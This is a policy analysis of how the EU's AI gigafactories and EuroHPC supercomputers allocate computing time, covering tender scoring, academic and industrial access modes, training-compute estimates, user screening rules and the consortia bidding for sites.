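The Phase 1 price is fixed for the whole contract. If rental prices fall as the chips age, the public bodies could end up paying more than other customers. For Phase 2, EuroHPC JU will use a formula that keeps one fifth of the price fixed and adjusts the other four fifths for inflation and the rental prices of three leading chips. If those rental prices halved and there was no inflation, the public would pay 40% less.

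### What the award formula rewards

EuroHPC JU ranks the bids by a final score out of 100. Half of the score comes from an assessment of technical quality, financial feasibility and potential impact. A quarter comes from the site's size and the services it offers, and the last quarter from the price. Multiplying out the weights gives:

| Criterion | Share of final score |
|---|---|
| Price of public computing time | 25% |
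| Technical quality | 20% |
| Financial feasibility | 20% |
| Size of the site | 12.5% |
| Services for public users | 12.5% |
| Potential impact: EU added value and technological sovereignty | 6% |
| Potential impact: European AI ecosystem | 4% |

The formula favours the public as a buyer because it gives price the largest weight. A bidder that charges twice as much as the cheapest one loses 12.5 points. Since the public bodies spend a fixed sum, a bidder that cuts its price has to give them more computing time. In the €400 million example, a cut from €2 to €1 would double the public share from 4,570 H100-equivalents to 9,130. Price competition is therefore the main way for the public to get a larger share, although EuroHPC JU can reject a bid whose price looks abnormally low.

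The formula gives much less weight to the benefits for European science and industry. The 4% for the AI ecosystem covers start-ups, small firms, major industries, public administrations and skills as well as science. A bid must earn at least 25 of the 40 marks for this criterion to stay in the competition, so a bid with full marks finishes only 1.5 points ahead of one that barely passes. For financial feasibility, that gap is 8 points.

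Serving a broad range of users also counts under some of the other criteria. As part of financial feasibility, evaluators consider whether a bidder plans to serve more of the European AI ecosystem over time, and the 12.5% for services depends on what public users will get. But a consortium could score very well with a solid financial plan, cheap public hours and a large site, even if it planned to sell most of the remaining capacity to a few big companies.

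## How do researchers get time on Europe's existing public supercomputers?

Researchers can use EuroHPC's existing supercomputers for free, but they have to apply for time. A group writes a proposal for one project, technical staff check it, and outside scientists also review the larger requests. A successful group gets an academic allocation, which is a fixed number of hours on a named machine. The decision takes between two weeks and six months, depending mainly on the size of the request. Since April 2025, small companies have had a separate, faster route, which they can use to train commercial models.

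EuroHPC JU hands out only part of each machine's time, from 35% on the smaller systems to 50% on larger ones, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The countries that helped pay for a machine allocate the rest under their own rules. For example, CSC, Finland's national computing centre, offered 13.1 million GPU hours in one call for projects starting in April 2026. (A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour.)

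### One project from proposal to final report

Suppose a university group wants to train a weather-forecasting model on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona with chips of the H100's generation. EuroHPC JU measures most academic allocations in node hours. A node is one server, and MareNostrum 5's AI nodes have four chips each, so one node hour on them equals four chip hours. The group needs 40,000 node hours, or 160,000 chip hours, enough to run 18 chips for a year. The group would normally apply for Regular Access, the main route for large research projects.

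The group would probably ask for a small Benchmark allocation first. EuroHPC JU (2025) offers these so that applicants can test how well their software runs across many nodes and include the results in a later proposal.

To be eligible, the group's university must be in the EU or in a country associated with certain EU funding programmes. The principal investigator, who leads the project, needs an employment contract that runs for more than three months after the allocation ends (Meštrović, 2023, *Calls for Access & Peer-Review*). EuroHPC JU also says the access is for open science, meaning that researchers make their results freely available.

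The proposal consists of an online form and a document on the project's scope and plan. A guide from the University of Stuttgart tells applicants to list their algorithms and show how well each one runs in parallel. They also have to estimate how much memory and disk space they will use and how much data the nodes will exchange. The guide says applications usually run to about ten pages.

EuroHPC JU's staff check the paperwork, and then the centre that hosts the machine assesses whether the project can run on it. Scientific reviewers judge only the proposals that pass this technical check, based on their excellence, their innovation and impact, and the quality of their work plans. In an earlier AI access mode, two independent experts scored each proposal from 0 to 5 on these three criteria (EuroHPC JU, 2024). A proposal needed at least 3 on every criterion and at least 10 in total.

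In Regular Access, a good proposal can still lose to better ones. The Access Resource Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers, ranks the proposals and recommends which should get time, according to EuroHPC JU (2025). EuroHPC's governing board then approves the selection. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists a Regular Access decision dated 27 July 2026, about four months after the spring deadline. If the weather group applied by the autumn deadline of 4 September, it should hear by early January 2027.

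The host centre then sets up the group's accounts. *EuroHPC Access*, a page for users of the Slovenian supercomputer HPC Vega, lists the steps as signing a data protection agreement and sending in a cryptographic key for logging in. The group has a year to use its hours. Under the 2024 terms, it could not get more hours later, and it could ask for an extension only if a technical problem had kept it from using its hours. Host centres also have their own rules. IT4Innovations (2022), the Czech national supercomputing centre, allows people to use its machines only within the scope of the approved project.

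The principal investigator must send EuroHPC JU a final report within three months of the project's end. Under the 2024 terms, the report covers the results and the group's experience of using the machine, and a group that does not submit one may lose the right to apply again. A year after the allocation ends, EuroHPC JU may publish the report with the whole team's names and institutions. Researchers must also acknowledge EuroHPC JU and the machine in their papers, and help with publicity if asked.

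Applicants under those terms also promised not to use the results for military purposes. EuroHPC JU (2021) set a similar limit before the AI access modes existed, restricting paid commercial use of its machines to civilian applications. But the promise covers what happens after the project, and no review step in the 2024 call checks it.

### The access modes

EuroHPC JU has five access modes for research and three for industry. The sizes below come from IT4Innovations' slides *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (late 2025), and the durations and decision times for the research modes come from its *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*.

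| Mode | Size | Duration | Decision time | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 200–2,500 node hours | Up to 3 months | 3 weeks | Researchers and developers testing software |
| Development | 800–4,500 node hours | 12 months | 3 weeks | Researchers and developers improving software |
| Regular | 20,000–1,800,000 node hours | 12 months | 4 months | Academia, industry, public sector |
| Extreme Scale | 100,000–3,000,000 node hours | 12 months | 6 months | Academia, industry, public sector |
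| AI for Science | 20,000–90,000 node hours | 6 months | 1 month | Scientists, public sector, companies in EU-funded research projects |
| Playground | 5,000 GPU hours | 1–3 months | 2 working days | Small firms, start-ups, new industrial users |
| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 GPU hours | 1–3 months | 4 working days | Small firms and start-ups with supercomputing experience |
| Large Scale | 50,000–2,400,000 GPU hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | 2 weeks | Companies with large AI projects |

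The ranges cover all the machines, and each machine has its own limits. IT4Innovations, for example, lists 20,000 to 100,000 node hours for MareNostrum 5's AI nodes.

Benchmark and Development proposals only have to be technically feasible. Outside experts review AI for Science proposals, but EuroHPC JU doesn't rank them against each other. Those that pass get time in the order they arrived, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). This helps explain why AI for Science takes one month rather than four.

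A typical AI for Science award gave one team 60,000 node hours over six months on MeluXina, a supercomputer in Luxembourg, according to *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, a web page by team member vantuan5644. Each MeluXina node has four A100 chips, the generation before the H100, so the award would keep about 55 chips running continuously for the six months. The team put the award's commercial value at around $300,000.

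Some projects skip the scientific review. Under EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), AI for Science applications from EU-funded research projects pass without further evaluation and get priority. This is a reasonable way to save time, because reviewers have already assessed these projects for their grants. But those reviewers were deciding whether to fund the research, and may have known little about the training runs it would involve. EuroHPC's governing board can also reserve time for initiatives it considers strategic for the EU. In October 2026, EuroHPC JU published the board's decision to endorse Destination Earth, the EU's project to build a detailed digital model of the planet, for time in 2027 and 2028.

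The United States has a comparable scheme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot. The National Science Foundation launched it in 2024 to give researchers time on government machines and on resources donated by companies.

### The industrial track

Companies could use EuroHPC's machines well before the AI Factories existed. In 2021, EuroHPC JU planned to set aside up to 20% of its computing time for paying commercial users, without peer review. By 2024, it also had a free access mode for AI, open to companies and public bodies, with peer review and a decision in about a month. In May 2024, the Council called for special access conditions for start-ups and small firms, as AIwire (2024) reported. The next month, four European AI start-ups won the Large AI Grand Challenge and shared 8 million computing hours, according to *EU Boosts European AI Developers with the AI Factories Call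 for Proposals*.

EuroHPC JU opened the current industrial modes in April 2025. They can take up to 30% of EuroHPC JU's share of computing time, while AI for Science can take up to 25%. On a machine where EuroHPC JU controls half the time, the industrial modes could use up to 15% of the machine's total time. On a machine the size of JUPITER, that would be equivalent to about 3,600 chips running all year, shared among many companies.

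Small AI companies, including start-ups, use these modes for free. Larger companies can pay for commercial access instead, according to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, a page from LUMI, the supercomputer centre in Finland.

Companies face a much lighter review than academic projects do. For Playground, they submit a brief application, and EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) specifies "no competitive selection process", only checks of eligibility and technical feasibility. Fast Lane works in much the same way. For Large Scale, a panel called the Industrial Innovation Group also judges each proposal, but only on innovation and impact. Start-ups that have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, an EU funding programme, skip further evaluation and go to the front of the queue.

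Start-ups get much faster decisions on large requests. The weather group would wait up to four months for a decision on 160,000 chip-hours, while a start-up could ask for 2.4 million, 15 times as many, and have an answer in two weeks. The faster decision makes sense because a start-up that waits four months may run out of money or fall behind its competitors.

### How large a training run an allocation allows

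Hours on a machine convert into FLOP with the formula used earlier for gigafactories. At 40% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit numbers, the Fast Lane maximum gives:

50,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10²² FLOP

The next table does the same for other modes. It assumes that every node has four H100-class chips, as on JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. The last column shows how long all of JUPITER's roughly 24,000 chips would take to do the same work.

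| Maximum allocation | Chip-hours | Training compute | Equivalent time on all of JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 13 minutes |
| Fast Lane | 50,000 | 7 × 10²² FLOP | 2 hours |
| AI for Science | 360,000 | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 15 hours |
| Large Scale | 2,400,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 days |
| Extreme Scale, if on AI nodes | 12,000,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 weeks |

A Fast Lane allocation therefore provides less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in EU law. Even a Large Scale allocation provides only about a third of it, or two thirds if the company trains in 8-bit.

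Extreme Scale has the highest figure of any mode, 3 million node hours, but IT4Innovations does not specify which machines this applies to. It might apply only to nodes without AI chips, which would be of little use for training a large model. JUPITER is available in this mode, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open*, and 3 million node hours there would provide 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3 Opus. However, IT4Innovations' slides also list a maximum of 220,000 node hours for JUPITER, apparently for Regular Access, which would provide only about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest allocation that clearly applies to AI chips is therefore the 2.4 million GPU hours in Large Scale.

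A single project can get more than that through a competition. In February 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) and the Commission invited entries to the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which offers one winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's overall computing capacity for a year. On JUPITER alone, 2.5% is about 600 chips, which could do 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. EuroHPC's other machines would add to this, so the winner might well come close to 10²⁵ FLOP.

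All of these runs would be far behind the frontier. Even 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP is less than 4% of the estimate for Grok 4, and under 2% of the rough estimates for the leading models of 2026.

### What the process reveals about a project

EuroHPC JU and the host centre usually know much more about an academic project than a cloud company knows about what its customers are doing. By the time the project starts, they have the names and employers of the people involved, the purpose of the work, the main algorithms and the number of hours. They also know how much memory the software needs and how well it runs on many nodes. During the project, the host centre's scheduling software records how many nodes each job uses and for how long. The final report describes the results.

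But the reviewers collect this information to decide whether a project is worthwhile and will run properly. None of their criteria is about how capable the finished model will be or what people might do with it. A proposal to train a powerful general-purpose model could score well because the result would be powerful. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* lists three general duties for users: acknowledging the machine in their publications, contributing to events and submitting a report. None of these would stop a training run, and the report comes after the run has finished.

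Reviewers also assess one allocation at a time. A group could save a partly trained model when its hours ran out and continue training under a new allocation, on a country's own share of the machine, or in a commercial cloud. The total computing power used to train the model might then be much larger than the amount requested in any one proposal.

A group could also run something other than what it proposed. Rules like IT4Innovations' forbid this, but the host centre would have to inspect the group's code or the pattern of its jobs to detect it. The fixed budget is a more reliable limit than the review. If the weather group secretly trained a chatbot, it would still have only 160,000 chip-hours, enough for about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

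## How do a gigafactory's access rules differ from academic allocation?

Most gigafactory customers will pass a check on who they are, sign a contract and pay. Academic researchers on EuroHPC's existing machines pay nothing, but they have to explain what they want to run. The nearest equivalent at a gigafactory will be Union access time, the EU's part of the public share. Many of its users will also pay nothing, but EuroHPC's governing board has not yet decided how they will apply or who, if anyone, will review their plans.

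In its 2025 proposal for the gigafactory regulation, the Commission promised that researchers, public bodies, start-ups and industry would have access, as they do at AI Factories. The comparison with AI Factories is fairly accurate for Union access time. But on the price assumptions used earlier, Union access time would be only about 4% to 11% of a large site in its first phase, and the consortium will sell most of the rest.

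### Union access time

In Article 12b of the EuroHPC Regulation, the Council of the EU reserved Union access time for people and organisations in EU member states, or in countries associated with Horizon Europe (the EU's research programme), the Digital Europe Programme or the Connecting Europe Facility. A Norwegian university would qualify, for example, but an American one would not. Eligibility depends on location rather than ownership, so a European subsidiary of an American company might also qualify unless the board adds a rule on who controls it.

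The users who must get free access under Article 12b(15) include bodies governed by public law, such as ministries and public universities. Small firms and scale-ups also pay nothing for "private innovation activities", which seems to cover training a model to sell. Companies of any size get free time for work related to research and innovation that the three EU programmes fund. Holders of a Seal of Excellence, a label for good proposals that the EU could not afford to fund, also get free time.

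The list does not include large companies developing their own products or, at least on a literal reading, private universities without an EU grant. The board may still give them free computing time, because the Council set the list as a minimum. The Council did not specify what users outside the list should pay.

The board must also reserve some computing resources for EU-funded research and innovation projects, with guaranteed availability and scheduling priority. The Council did not set the amount. It also told the board to write specific rules for projects that are strategic for the EU or related to security, but did not define either category. The board has already endorsed reserved time on the existing supercomputers for a strategic project, Destination Earth. It could do the same for a large AI model at a gigafactory.

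Under Article 12b(16), the board must monitor how much time each type of user gets, compare these shares with demand, and correct any significant imbalance. Start-ups could use most of the time if universities rarely applied, but the board would have to step in if start-ups took nearly all the hours while universities waited. Member states may also donate some of their own hours to the EU, and the board must use these primarily for start-ups and small firms. Commercial users could therefore take much of the Union's access time without anyone breaking the rules.

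The board has yet to set:

- the application procedure and the criteria for choosing between users
- the maximum size and length of an allocation
- the amount of time reserved for EU-funded projects
- the rules for strategic and security projects
- what users must report about their work.

It could copy the access modes on EuroHPC's existing machines, including their fast routes for companies. Article 12b does not require it to use scientific peer review. A decision on these conditions needs the support of the Commission and at least 55% of the participating EU member states, representing at least 65% of their combined population. Non-EU members of EuroHPC, such as Norway and Türkiye, cannot vote on them.

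None of this covers the rest of the public share, which is at least half of it and belongs to the states that pay for it. In answers written before the tender, EuroHPC JU left each state to manage, allocate and use its own hours. In its June slides, EuroHPC JU also gave the public buyers a right to resell the time or redistribute it commercially. A ministry could give its hours to universities through a scientific competition, or sell them to a company training a chatbot. The final users of the public share may therefore be private, even though public bodies buy it.

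### Free time for frontier models

Article 12b(11) allows the EU to give free computing time to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models". EuroHPC JU must choose these projects through an EU-wide open competition, and the finished models must be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. Member states may add computing time of their own. So even the part of a gigafactory most like academic computing could host a training run intended to produce a frontier model.

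The Frontier AI Grand Challenge was the first competition of this kind since the Council adopted Article 12b. Its winner gets up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC's existing machines for a year. EuroHPC JU (2026) called it the "second competition", presumably counting the Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024 as the first. The 2024 winners had to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. They could then release the model for non-commercial use or just publish their research findings.

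Entrants to the new challenge had to propose a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. According to the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca, a private company established and controlled in the EU had to lead each team, although universities could join. Applicants also needed expertise in all the EU's official languages and a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters. Few university groups could have met these conditions on their own.

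The winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The consortium plans an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages. Domyn (2026) says it provides AI for highly regulated industries.

The prize is small for a model of this size. A year's use of 2.5% of JUPITER comes to the 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP calculated earlier. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. For a model that uses all 400 billion parameters on every token, this gives:

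7.5 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 400 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 trillion tokens

Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for a model of similar size in 2024. To get around the problem, EuroHPC JU suggested a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. If it used a tenth of them, the same compute budget would cover about 31 trillion tokens. EuroHPC's other machines could add more compute, but the total would still be far below the estimates for the frontier models of 2026. EUROPA's model will therefore probably be "frontier" by the competition's definition rather than by training compute.

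A gigafactory could support a somewhat larger prize. If the EU spends the full €200 million on the first phase of a Lot 2 site that uses GB300 chips, its hours suited to training would provide 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year in 16-bit training at €2.90 per H100-equivalent hour, or 1.9 × 10²⁵ at €1. If the board gave all those hours to one winner, a single site could provide between one and two and a half times the challenge's compute budget on JUPITER.

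### How customers get into the commercial share

The consortium chooses its customers for the commercial share and agrees a price with each. Customers do not have to submit a research plan or compete on merit. A company that wants 5,000 chips for three months mainly needs enough money and an operator with that many chips free.

The consortium must still screen its users. In the tender, EuroHPC JU requires a "robust screening mechanism" for access requests across the whole site, including capacity that anchor customers, such as cloud companies, buy and resell. The duty to supervise and screen final end-users applies "without exception", whatever the commercial arrangement.

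EuroHPC JU lets each bidder design its own mechanism for checking customers. The tender does not list the questions a consortium must ask, the documents it must collect or how often it must recheck a customer. Evaluators will treat the mechanism as an award criterion rather than an eligibility condition, so a bidder with a weak plan would lose marks but might not be disqualified.

#### Which countries' users may have access

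In its June slides, EuroHPC JU allowed users "only from like-minded countries" and applied the same conditions to them as to bidders. But in the tender a month later, it described the sites as open to a "global user base". The slides were preliminary, and the tender takes precedence where they conflict.

Gigafactory access rules may differ less from academic allocation than they appear to. Under Article 12b(17), the contract with each consortium must apply the same eligibility conditions to non-EU users as to non-EU consortium members. Annex 7 of the tender lists 64 eligible countries and territories for bidders, including the United States, India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but not China or Russia. If consortia use this list for customers too, "global" access will cover most of the EU's partners rather than the whole world.

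EuroHPC JU checks where most companies in a bid are established, but applies its strict ownership test only to the coordinator, the member that leads the consortium. If the consortium checked only where its customers were established, it would let in a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

In a letter on gigafactories, the AI association EAIF (2026) called for tighter limits. It wanted capacity reserved for European users, and allocations to non-EU entities approved in advance, and only if they demonstrably benefited Europe's strategic interests. It argued that giving publicly funded capacity to non-European companies would defeat the purpose of the scheme, especially if they were the big cloud providers whose dominance it was supposed to reduce.

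EuroHPC JU chose a looser rule, probably for financial reasons. Large cloud companies can sign contracts big enough to help a consortium borrow, and EuroHPC JU expects them to make the sites viable in the first phase. Excluding these companies might leave some consortia without enough customers.

#### What the Public Governance Body can approve

The Public Governance Body will have one representative from the Commission and one from each national authority that buys time at the site, according to the June slides. Under Article 12b(18), the consortium needs its approval before it makes:

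- an access agreement with an entity from a non-EU country that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security
- a substantial change to the site's legal or financial structure, or to who controls it, that affects the public funders' interests
- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose.

EuroHPC JU bases the approval of access agreements on Article I.18 of the model Framework Contract and on Article 12b, so a consortium that skipped approval would have a legal and a contractual problem.

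This power covers only some access agreements. An EU company's agreement would not need approval, however large the model it planned to train. Most agreements with companies from friendly countries might not need it either. The tender does not specify who decides whether an agreement "might raise concerns". The consortium will probably have to make the first judgement, even though it earns money from the contract.

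The body will also regularly monitor the types of users at the site and how well the consortium screens them. If it finds the screening too weak, EuroHPC JU lets it "suggest" extra measures. The consortium could presumably decline, although it would have reason to keep its public customers happy.

#### Why anchor customers keep their autonomy

An anchor customer may run its part of the site almost as if it were its own data centre. EuroHPC JU gives it "operational autonomy" over its chips and the services it sells. The customer is also responsible for the data in its part. Its services are exempt from the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the gigafactory, including the requirement to keep data in the EU. The consortium must prevent unauthorised access to the underlying facility.

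This autonomy is in some tension with the duty to screen every final user. A cloud company may have thousands of customers and usually keeps their names confidential. The consortium could ask for a customer list, have the cloud company do the screening, or check its procedures from time to time. The tender allows all three, but they would give the consortium very different amounts of information.

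### Service layers and large blocks of chips

EuroHPC JU divides the services at a gigafactory into three layers. Layer 1 gives experts managed access to the chips themselves, along with storage, networking and job-scheduling software, and users bring their own programs. This layer suits large research institutions and companies with strong AI teams, and is the most like renting a cluster from a cloud company.

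Layer 2 is a development platform with common AI software already installed, tools for tracking experiments and a registry of finished models. A small team can use it to train or adapt a model without managing the machines. EuroHPC JU considers this layer particularly relevant for scientists. Layer 3 provides finished AI services, such as models hosted by the operator, translation tools and software for checking compliance with EU law. Its users need no AI developers of their own.

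Layers 1 and 2 share the 50% or 60% of initial public hours set aside for access and development, although the buyers may adjust this split by up to 10%. The buyers can divide the hours between the two layers as they like, and they pay the Layer 2 price for both. Later contracts may have a different mix, so a country that wanted to train a national model, for example, could ask for more Layer 1 and 2 time in its next contract.

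Gigafactories also differ from academic allocation in the large share they give to Layer 3. Up to half of a gigafactory's initial public hours will go to services that people use in their everyday work. On its existing machines, EuroHPC JU excludes production use and limits inference to a small part of an allocation, according to Connic, a company that sells AI software.

A clause in the contract lets public buyers ask for one undivided block of chips. The consortium must try to give such a job priority and arrange it by mutual agreement, but only "to the extent possible". If other customers have already booked the chips, the consortium can probably refuse without breaking the contract.

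Only the public buyers can make the request, so a start-up with free Union access time would have to persuade EuroHPC JU or a national authority to make it. A commercial customer can negotiate a guaranteed block in its own contract and demand compensation if the operator does not deliver. A paying customer may therefore be in a stronger position for a very large training run than the public bodies that helped to finance the site.

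This may also be a problem for the time reserved for EU-funded research. The Council requires guaranteed availability for these projects, but a guaranteed number of hours doesn't ensure access to thousands of chips at once. A project could receive all its hours in small blocks and still be unable to train its model efficiently.

### The three kinds of access compared

| | Academic allocation | Union access time | Commercial share |
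|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | EuroHPC JU and the host centre, with outside scientists for larger requests | The governing board sets the rules but has yet to choose the reviewers | The consortium or an anchor customer, with approval from the Public Governance Body for some non-EU customers |
| On what test | Technical feasibility, and scientific merit for larger requests | Location and type of user; an open competition for some frontier models; other criteria to follow | Ability to pay, and screening of the user |
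| Price | Free | Free for public bodies, small firms, scale-ups and EU-funded projects | Agreed by contract |
| What is reported | A final report on the project | A yearly audit report and usage data from the operator; users' own duties to follow | Types of user, to the Public Governance Body; no published duty to report on each project |
| Who sees the workload | Reviewers see the plan and the host centre sees the jobs | The operator sees the jobs; reviewers may see a plan | The operator or the anchor customer, depending on the contract and service layer |

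The yearly audit report goes to the governing board by 31 January. Under Article 12b(17), it only has to cover Union access time, so the board will not routinely receive the same data about the rest of the site.

### Three applicants

#### A university group

The weather-forecasting group from the previous section would be eligible for Union access time if it worked at a public university in the EU, and it would pay nothing. It needs 160,000 hours on H100-class chips, or about 64,000 hours on GB300s. If the project had EU funding, it could also use the reserved time. The group would probably choose Layer 2, unless it had its own engineers. Its application might be as detailed as now or much shorter, depending on the rules the board writes.

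The group could also apply to its own government or buy the time commercially. At €1 per H100-equivalent hour, 64,000 GB300 hours would cost about €290,000. That is a lot for most research groups, so the commercial share is unlikely to attract many ordinary academic projects.

A larger research consortium might want far more compute. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* announces a nine-billion-parameter model that the European consortium trained on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 chips of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. This would have taken roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The EU's training hours at one Lot 2 site could supply that much in about a month, even at the higher price of €2.90. OpenEuroLLM also published the training data, code and logs, so outsiders can examine the training in detail. Neither the Council nor EuroHPC JU requires a gigafactory's commercial customers to publish anything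 similar.

#### A European start-up

A Finnish start-up that wanted to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP could, as a small firm, get Union access time for free, even if it planned to sell the model. But the run would take about 2.8 million GB300 hours. That is more than the EU's yearly training hours at one site if the price is €2.90 an hour, and about half of them if it is €1. The board seems unlikely to give one company so much through an ordinary application.

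The start-up would have a better chance in a competition for open frontier models, but it would have to make its model widely available. It might also have to show a record of building large models, as entrants to the Frontier AI Grand Challenge did. EuroHPC JU would then need to request a large block of chips from the consortium, which might not have enough available.

Buying the time would be simpler. At the same prices as the public bodies, the run would cost €13 million to €37 million. The start-up would have to pass the user screening, but it would not need to publish the model or persuade a panel that the work was innovative. A well-funded company in a hurry would probably choose this route.

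#### An American developer

An American developer would not qualify for Union access time unless it applied through a European subsidiary, and the board might disallow that. It could instead rent chips in the commercial share from an American cloud company that is already an anchor customer. If it rented 5,000 GB300s for 90 days and ran them at 40% utilisation, it could do about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of 16-bit training, four times what the Finnish start-up wanted.

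The cloud company would need an access agreement with the consortium. If the agreement might raise strategic or security concerns, the Public Governance Body would have to approve it first. The developer would contract with the cloud company, so it is unclear whether the body would see that contract. The body might approve the cloud company once and leave individual customers to the screening mechanism.

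The consortium would still have to screen the developer as a final end-user. The United States is on the list of eligible countries, so an established American company should pass easily. The developer could keep its data outside the EU, and the cloud company would control the day-to-day use of the chips. No published rule would require the developer to tell the consortium how large a model it was training.

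The result might be different if the developer wanted most of the site. The Public Governance Body could reasonably see this as a threat to European autonomy, or as a significant change in the site's strategic purpose. Its objection would be to an American company using so much of a European facility, so a European company could use the same number of chips for the same training run without raising it.

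### Checking users and checking workloads

The published screening rules for gigafactories mainly cover who the user is. Academic review also covers what the user wants to run, but not whether the model might be dangerous.

A few conditions at a gigafactory depend on what the customer is working on. If a customer uses the site for sensitive purposes, such as defence-related research, EuroHPC JU requires stronger physical security and cybersecurity. The operator would need to know something about the project to apply this rule, but the rule is meant to protect the work from outsiders and does not require the operator to judge whether the work should go ahead. EuroHPC JU explicitly welcomes dual-use (civilian and military) applications, whereas applicants for academic AI time in 2024 had to promise not to use their results for military purposes.

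The Framework Contract may add some further checks. EuroHPC JU's summary of the contract's security conditions includes compliance with any American restrictions on the use of advanced American chips. Almost every bidder will probably want such chips, and American export law restricts certain buyers and certain uses, including some weapons work. A consortium might therefore have to ask some customers what they plan to do. The other conditions in the summary are about keeping the chips at the site and the data in the EU. The summary includes no requirement to review training plans or measure the size of a training run.

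The duty to "supervise" end-users could mean more than checking their names and countries. A strict consortium might ask every large customer to describe its project, and Article I.18 gives the public side a contractual basis for examining some agreements with non-EU customers. But EuroHPC JU also wants companies to feel certain that they will keep exclusive control of their data and AI models, and a consortium that asked too many questions could lose customers to an ordinary cloud provider.

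The amount of checking will therefore depend partly on what the winning consortia offer. Lot 1 bidders can still strengthen their screening plans before EuroHPC JU's February deadline. Evaluators could give higher marks to a plan that covers workloads, but the tender does not require bidders to propose one.

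## Who is likely to use the gigafactories, and for what?

Most of a gigafactory's computing time will probably go to running finished models and adapting existing ones. Telecoms and cloud companies will sell this time, mostly to businesses and governments. Some European developers may train large models there, but the leading one, Mistral, is already building its own sites. EU money is therefore clearly moving towards commercial AI, but it is less clear that it is moving towards frontier training. Because the same chips can train and run models, the mix could change quickly if a developer wanted a large block of computing time.

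### Who is bidding

Lot 2 bids were due on 3 December, and EuroHPC JU had not published a list of bidders by 5 December. When EuroHPC JU changed the deadlines in November, it also discarded every draft and finished bid in its system, so Lot 2 bidders had four weeks to file again. Most of what we know about the bids comes from the companies and from press reports before the deadline.

Shortly before the tender opened, only about ten of the 76 groups that responded in 2025 still expected to bid. The table shows the best-known projects. Each project's lot is inferred from the lot its country backs, as listed in Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

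| Bid | Lot | Location | Companies and public bodies involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 2 | Móra la Nova, Catalonia | Telefónica, ACS, Santander, Multiverse Computing, Spanish and Catalan governments |
| Portugal | 2 | Sines | Banco Português de Fomento, the state development bank, steers the bid |
| Germany, several groups | 2 | Various | Deutsche Telekom, Schwarz Digits and Polarise have all shown interest |
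| AION | 1 | France | Iliad, Scaleway, Orange, EDF, Capgemini and others |
| AI Gigafactory Northern | 1 | Oulu (Finland), Iru (Estonia), Valmiera (Latvia), a Swedish site to be chosen | Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda, Skeleton |

In Spain, the state would be an owner as well as a customer. The telecoms company Telefónica, the builder ACS and the bank Santander together hold 47% of the project company, according to Revista Ejecutivos' *Telefónica, ACS y Santander controlarán el 47 % de la gigafactoría* (2026). Multiverse Computing, which makes AI models smaller and cheaper to run, has another 4%, giving private shareholders a narrow majority. The Spanish government holds about 48% and approved €719 million for the project in June (TIC's en la Web, *719 millones para la gigafactoría*, 2026). The tender gives public bodies a role only as customers, but a government can evidently still buy a stake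 in the consortium.

The Spanish bid seems to have come together late. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described it as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. The Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the site about two weeks before bids closed, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026).

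The German companies SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Siemens, Ionos and the Schwarz Group first tried to bid together but could not agree on a concept, and several consortia then came forward separately, according to heise online's *Selection process for AI gigafactories*. Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's technology arm, were still among the contenders when the tender opened (Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026)). A week later, the Düsseldorf cloud company Polarise (2026) announced that it also planned to join a bid.

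AION plans to build much more than Lot 1 requires. It has about €10 billion of committed investment, according to TeckNexus' *France's AION Consortium Bids for EU AI Gigafactory*. Its long-term plan is for 200 MW and the equivalent of 288,000 H100s, almost four times the Lot 1 minimum. If fully built, France's "medium" gigafactory would be much bigger than the minimum for a "large" one.

The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn* describes Telefónica's bid and consortia from Germany and the Netherlands as AION's most credible rivals. But a site needs money from its host country, and the Netherlands isn't among the 18 states that had signed the joint purchasing agreement by July. A Romanian project on the Black Sea faces the same problem.

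The Nordic-Baltic group wants to run its sites as one gigafactory. Nokia would supply the network between them, and the cloud companies Nscale and Verda would provide platforms for training and running models (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). At least one site would still have to reach 75,000 H100-equivalents.

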